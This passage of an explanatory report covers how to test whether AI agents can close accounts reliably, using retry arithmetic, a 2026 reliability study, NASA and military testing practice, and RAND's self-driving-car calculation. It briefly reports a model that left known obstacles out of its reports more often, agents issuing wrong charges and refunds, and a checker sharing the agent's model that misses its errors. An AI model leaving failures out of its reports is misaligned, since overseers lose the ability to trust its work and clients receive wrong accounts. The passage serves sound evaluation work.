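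The retries help a lot, but they also raise the share of wrong deliveries from 8% to 12%, because the checker has more chances to accept a bad result. Of the closes the checker accepts, 57 in 65 (88%) are right, however many tries the product allows, so adding tries can never bring this product to 90%. To reach 90% with three tries, it would need a checker that accepts no more than about 5% of wrong results.

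The Fermat run is poor evidence about bookkeeping, partly because no program can check a set of accounts as well as Lean checks a proof. Lean rejects almost every wrong step, so the agents could fail thousands of times without harming the final proof.

#### Errors that repeat

An agent that misunderstands a tax rule will probably misunderstand it again on the second try. The third row below assumes a correlation of 0.7 between tries and a beta distribution of success rates across closes. That correlation is roughly what repeated runs on desktop software implied for two leading models. The fourth row assumes that the agent always succeeds on 60% of closes and always fails on the rest. Both rows assume that the checker judges each result independently.

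| | Right | Wrong | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| One try | 57% | 8% | 35% |
| Up to three independent tries | 84% | 12% | 4% |
| Up to three tries, correlation 0.7 | 67% | 17% | 15% |
| Up to three tries, the same closes always fail | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Up to three independent tries, checker accepts half of wrong results | 73% | 26% | 1% |

With a correlation of 0.7, retries raise the rate of correct closes by only about ten percentage points over a single try, and they more than double wrong deliveries. The last row shows what could happen if the checker tends to miss the agent's errors, for example because both use the same model. Almost nothing is left unresolved, which would reassure someone who saw only that figure. A tester should therefore measure the whole product on real closes instead of calculating its success rate from separate figures for the agent and the checker.

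#### Handing hard cases to people

Suppose a bookkeeper takes over every unresolved close and gets it right. With one try, 92% of all closes are right, above the 90% standard. With three independent tries, only 88% are right. The extra tries reduce the bookkeeper's work from 35 closes in a hundred to four, but four more clients in every hundred receive wrong accounts.

The 92% is for a service in which a person does a third of the work. The agent completes 57% of the closes correctly on its own. An agent that handed over all but the ten easiest closes in every hundred could have a perfect record. Results for such a service should include the share of all tasks that the agent completed correctly without people, the share it handed over, and the share it delivered with errors.

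### Four qualities of a reliable agent

To hand over the right cases, an agent or its checker must recognise when a result is likely to be wrong. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), the study behind Princeton's reliability tracker, calls this predictability and treats it as one of four qualities. The four come from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers have long distinguished reliability from average performance.

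| Quality | Meaning | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task | Five runs of each task | Low in all models |
| Robustness | It copes with changed conditions | Failing tools, different data formats and reworded instructions | Most models handle failing tools and new formats well, but many still do worse after rewording |
| Predictability | Its confidence shows when it is likely to fail | The agent rates its confidence after each task | Average confidence has become more accurate, but many agents still can't tell good results from bad |
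| Safety | Its failures cause limited harm | A language model looks for broken rules and rates their severity | Recent models break fewer rules, but wrong charges and refunds remain common |

The 15 models in the study came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and were released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The researchers used 165 tasks from GAIA and 26 airline customer service tasks from τ-bench, leaving out another 24 in which earlier researchers had found errors. Their overall score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. They report safety separately because an average could hide rare but severe harm.

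The tracker recorded a slow rise in reliability overall, with moderate improvement on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA, whose tasks are more open-ended. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

The result on predictability matters most for handing over work. Suppose an agent assigns 90% confidence to every close and gets 90% of them right. Its confidence is accurate on average, but the bookkeeper can't use it to decide which closes to check. On GAIA, some of the most recent models were worse than earlier ones at distinguishing their successes from their failures.

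*New Paper*, the team's announcement of an earlier version, lists three ways the researchers could be wrong. First, their choice of measures is partly subjective, although they fixed the list before running the experiments. Second, very high accuracy could make the other qualities unimportant, but they think it would have to reach 99.9% to 99.999% for unattended, high-stakes work. Third, reliability may be improving quickly, even if more slowly than accuracy. Extending the trend in a straight line would bring agents to full reliability in about three years, but the team doubts that forecast because it expects going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

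The study also used only one set of agent software per benchmark, and its measure of predictability depends partly on accuracy. An agent that always states its true average success rate scores 0.75 if it succeeds half the time and 0.91 if it succeeds 90% of the time, even though it can't tell its successes from its failures. The individual measurements are therefore more informative than the overall score.

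Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that fails unpredictably on one task in ten may be a good assistant, because someone reviews its work, but still be unfit to work unattended. An accounting firm could therefore have good reason to keep reviewing every close even after an agent passed the 179-close test.

### What older engineering practice adds

NASA rates the readiness of new technology on a nine-level scale. At level 4, components work together in a laboratory. At level 6, a prototype works in a realistic environment, and at level 7 it works in the environment where people will use it. Level 8 means the finished system has passed its qualification tests, and level 9 means it has worked in actual missions.

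An agent that solves well-specified accounting exercises would be at about level 4 on this scale. Closing copies of real accounts, with people playing the colleagues, would put it at level 6, and a supervised trial with a few live clients would put it at level 7. The scale helps show the conditions in which an agent has worked, but not how often it worked, so an agent could reach level 7 with one good month.

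The US armed forces address this by separating developmental from operational testing. In developmental tests, engineers look for faults and fix them. In operational tests, ordinary users work with the system under realistic conditions to find out whether it is good enough for the job. For major weapon systems, US law bars the contractor's employees from the operational test, except in roles they would also have in the field.

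That exception is a good rule for agents. If every customer can call the maker's help line, the firm may call it during the test, and the tester records the call as part of the product. An engineer who watches the logs and quietly restarts the agent belongs in the developmental test. By this standard, the compiler project was a very informative developmental test.

#### How many miles prove a car safe

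Operational tests work best when failures are fairly common. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND study, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they are as safe as human drivers. In the United States in 2013, 1.09 people died per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour.

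The formula is the same one that gives 29 runs without a failure for a 90% success rate:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

where C is the confidence and R is the chance of getting through one mile, or one task, without a failure. More realistic tests allow for some deaths. If the cars were truly 20% safer than people, showing this with 95% confidence and an 80% chance of success would take about 11 billion miles, or 500 years with the same fleet.

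Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone can't prove self-driving cars safe before they go on sale. They recommended adding other methods, such as simulation, along with pilot studies and regulations that change as evidence accumulates.

A 90% success rate is far easier to test, because one failure in ten is common enough to count. Agents can also work on many closes at once, though accountants still have to review each one. Rare, serious failures pose the same problem as they do with cars. Showing with 95% confidence that an agent leaks confidential wage data in fewer than one close in 10,000 would take about 30,000 closes without a leak. A firm with 400 clients handles 4,800 closes a year, so it would need more than six years.

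By then, the firm would no longer be using the same agent. This is the biggest difference from the RAND calculation, which treats the fleet as one system with a constant failure rate. METR added Claude Opus 4.5 to its results in December 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6, its successor, in February 2026. The old model's records provide some evidence about the new one, but a new model can improve in some respects and get worse in others. For instance, GPT-6.2 Astra left known obstacles out of its reports more often than GPT-6 Astra.

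### A checklist for sustained capability

A tester can call a result sustained capability if the answer to each of these questions is yes; otherwise, it is a demonstration.

1. Can customers use the exact combination of model, software, instructions and checker that the tester used?
2. Did someone other than the agent's maker draw the tasks at random, after the maker had finished adjusting the agent?
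3. Does the count include every task the agent started, including those that people abandoned or took over?
4. Did the agent get only the help and the budget that a customer would provide?
5. Does each run include all retries and checks, along with their full cost?
6. Do the results separate work the agent finished correctly, work it handed over and work it delivered wrong?
7. Did the requests come in the users' own words, and did ordinary faults such as a failed bank download stay in the test?
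8. Did the agent meet the standard over several month-ends, including corrections that people discovered later?
9. Has the agent passed the required tests since its last change?

### When to test again

Princeton's *Key Findings* recommends repeating tests at regular intervals, because an agent's performance can decline without anyone noticing. A full test after every small correction would be too expensive, so the rule below depends on what changed. Until the agent passes, a bookkeeper reviews every close before it takes effect.

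| Change | Test on new closes | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| A new model, or different instructions, tools, permissions or checker | 179 closes | At most 11 failures |
| A new kind of client | 179 closes from such clients | At most 11 failures |
| A software fix that shouldn't affect the agent's decisions | 60 closes | At most 5 failures; otherwise the full test |
| No known change | 20 random closes a month from live work | At most 5 failures in each quarter's 60; otherwise the full test |

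The 60-close test can warn of a decline, but it can't establish a 90% success rate. An agent with a true rate of 95% passes it 92% of the time, and one that has fallen to 85% passes only 10% of the time. An agent at exactly 90% passes 44% of the time, so a small decline could go unnoticed for several quarters. A serious breach, such as sending wages to a customer, should stop unattended work immediately, whatever the count.

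If the firm adopts a new model every three months, reviewing the four full tests takes 2,864 hours a year at four hours per close. Its 4,800 closes would take bookkeepers 38,400 hours, so the reviews use about 7% of the time the agent might save. The firm could reduce the review time by skipping some models, if the maker agrees to keep the old version available.

A company with one set of accounts can't do this alone, because it closes its books only twelve times a year and would need fifteen years to collect 179 closes. It has to rely on tests by an accounting firm or another independent body, and it should check that those tests used the version it is about to buy.
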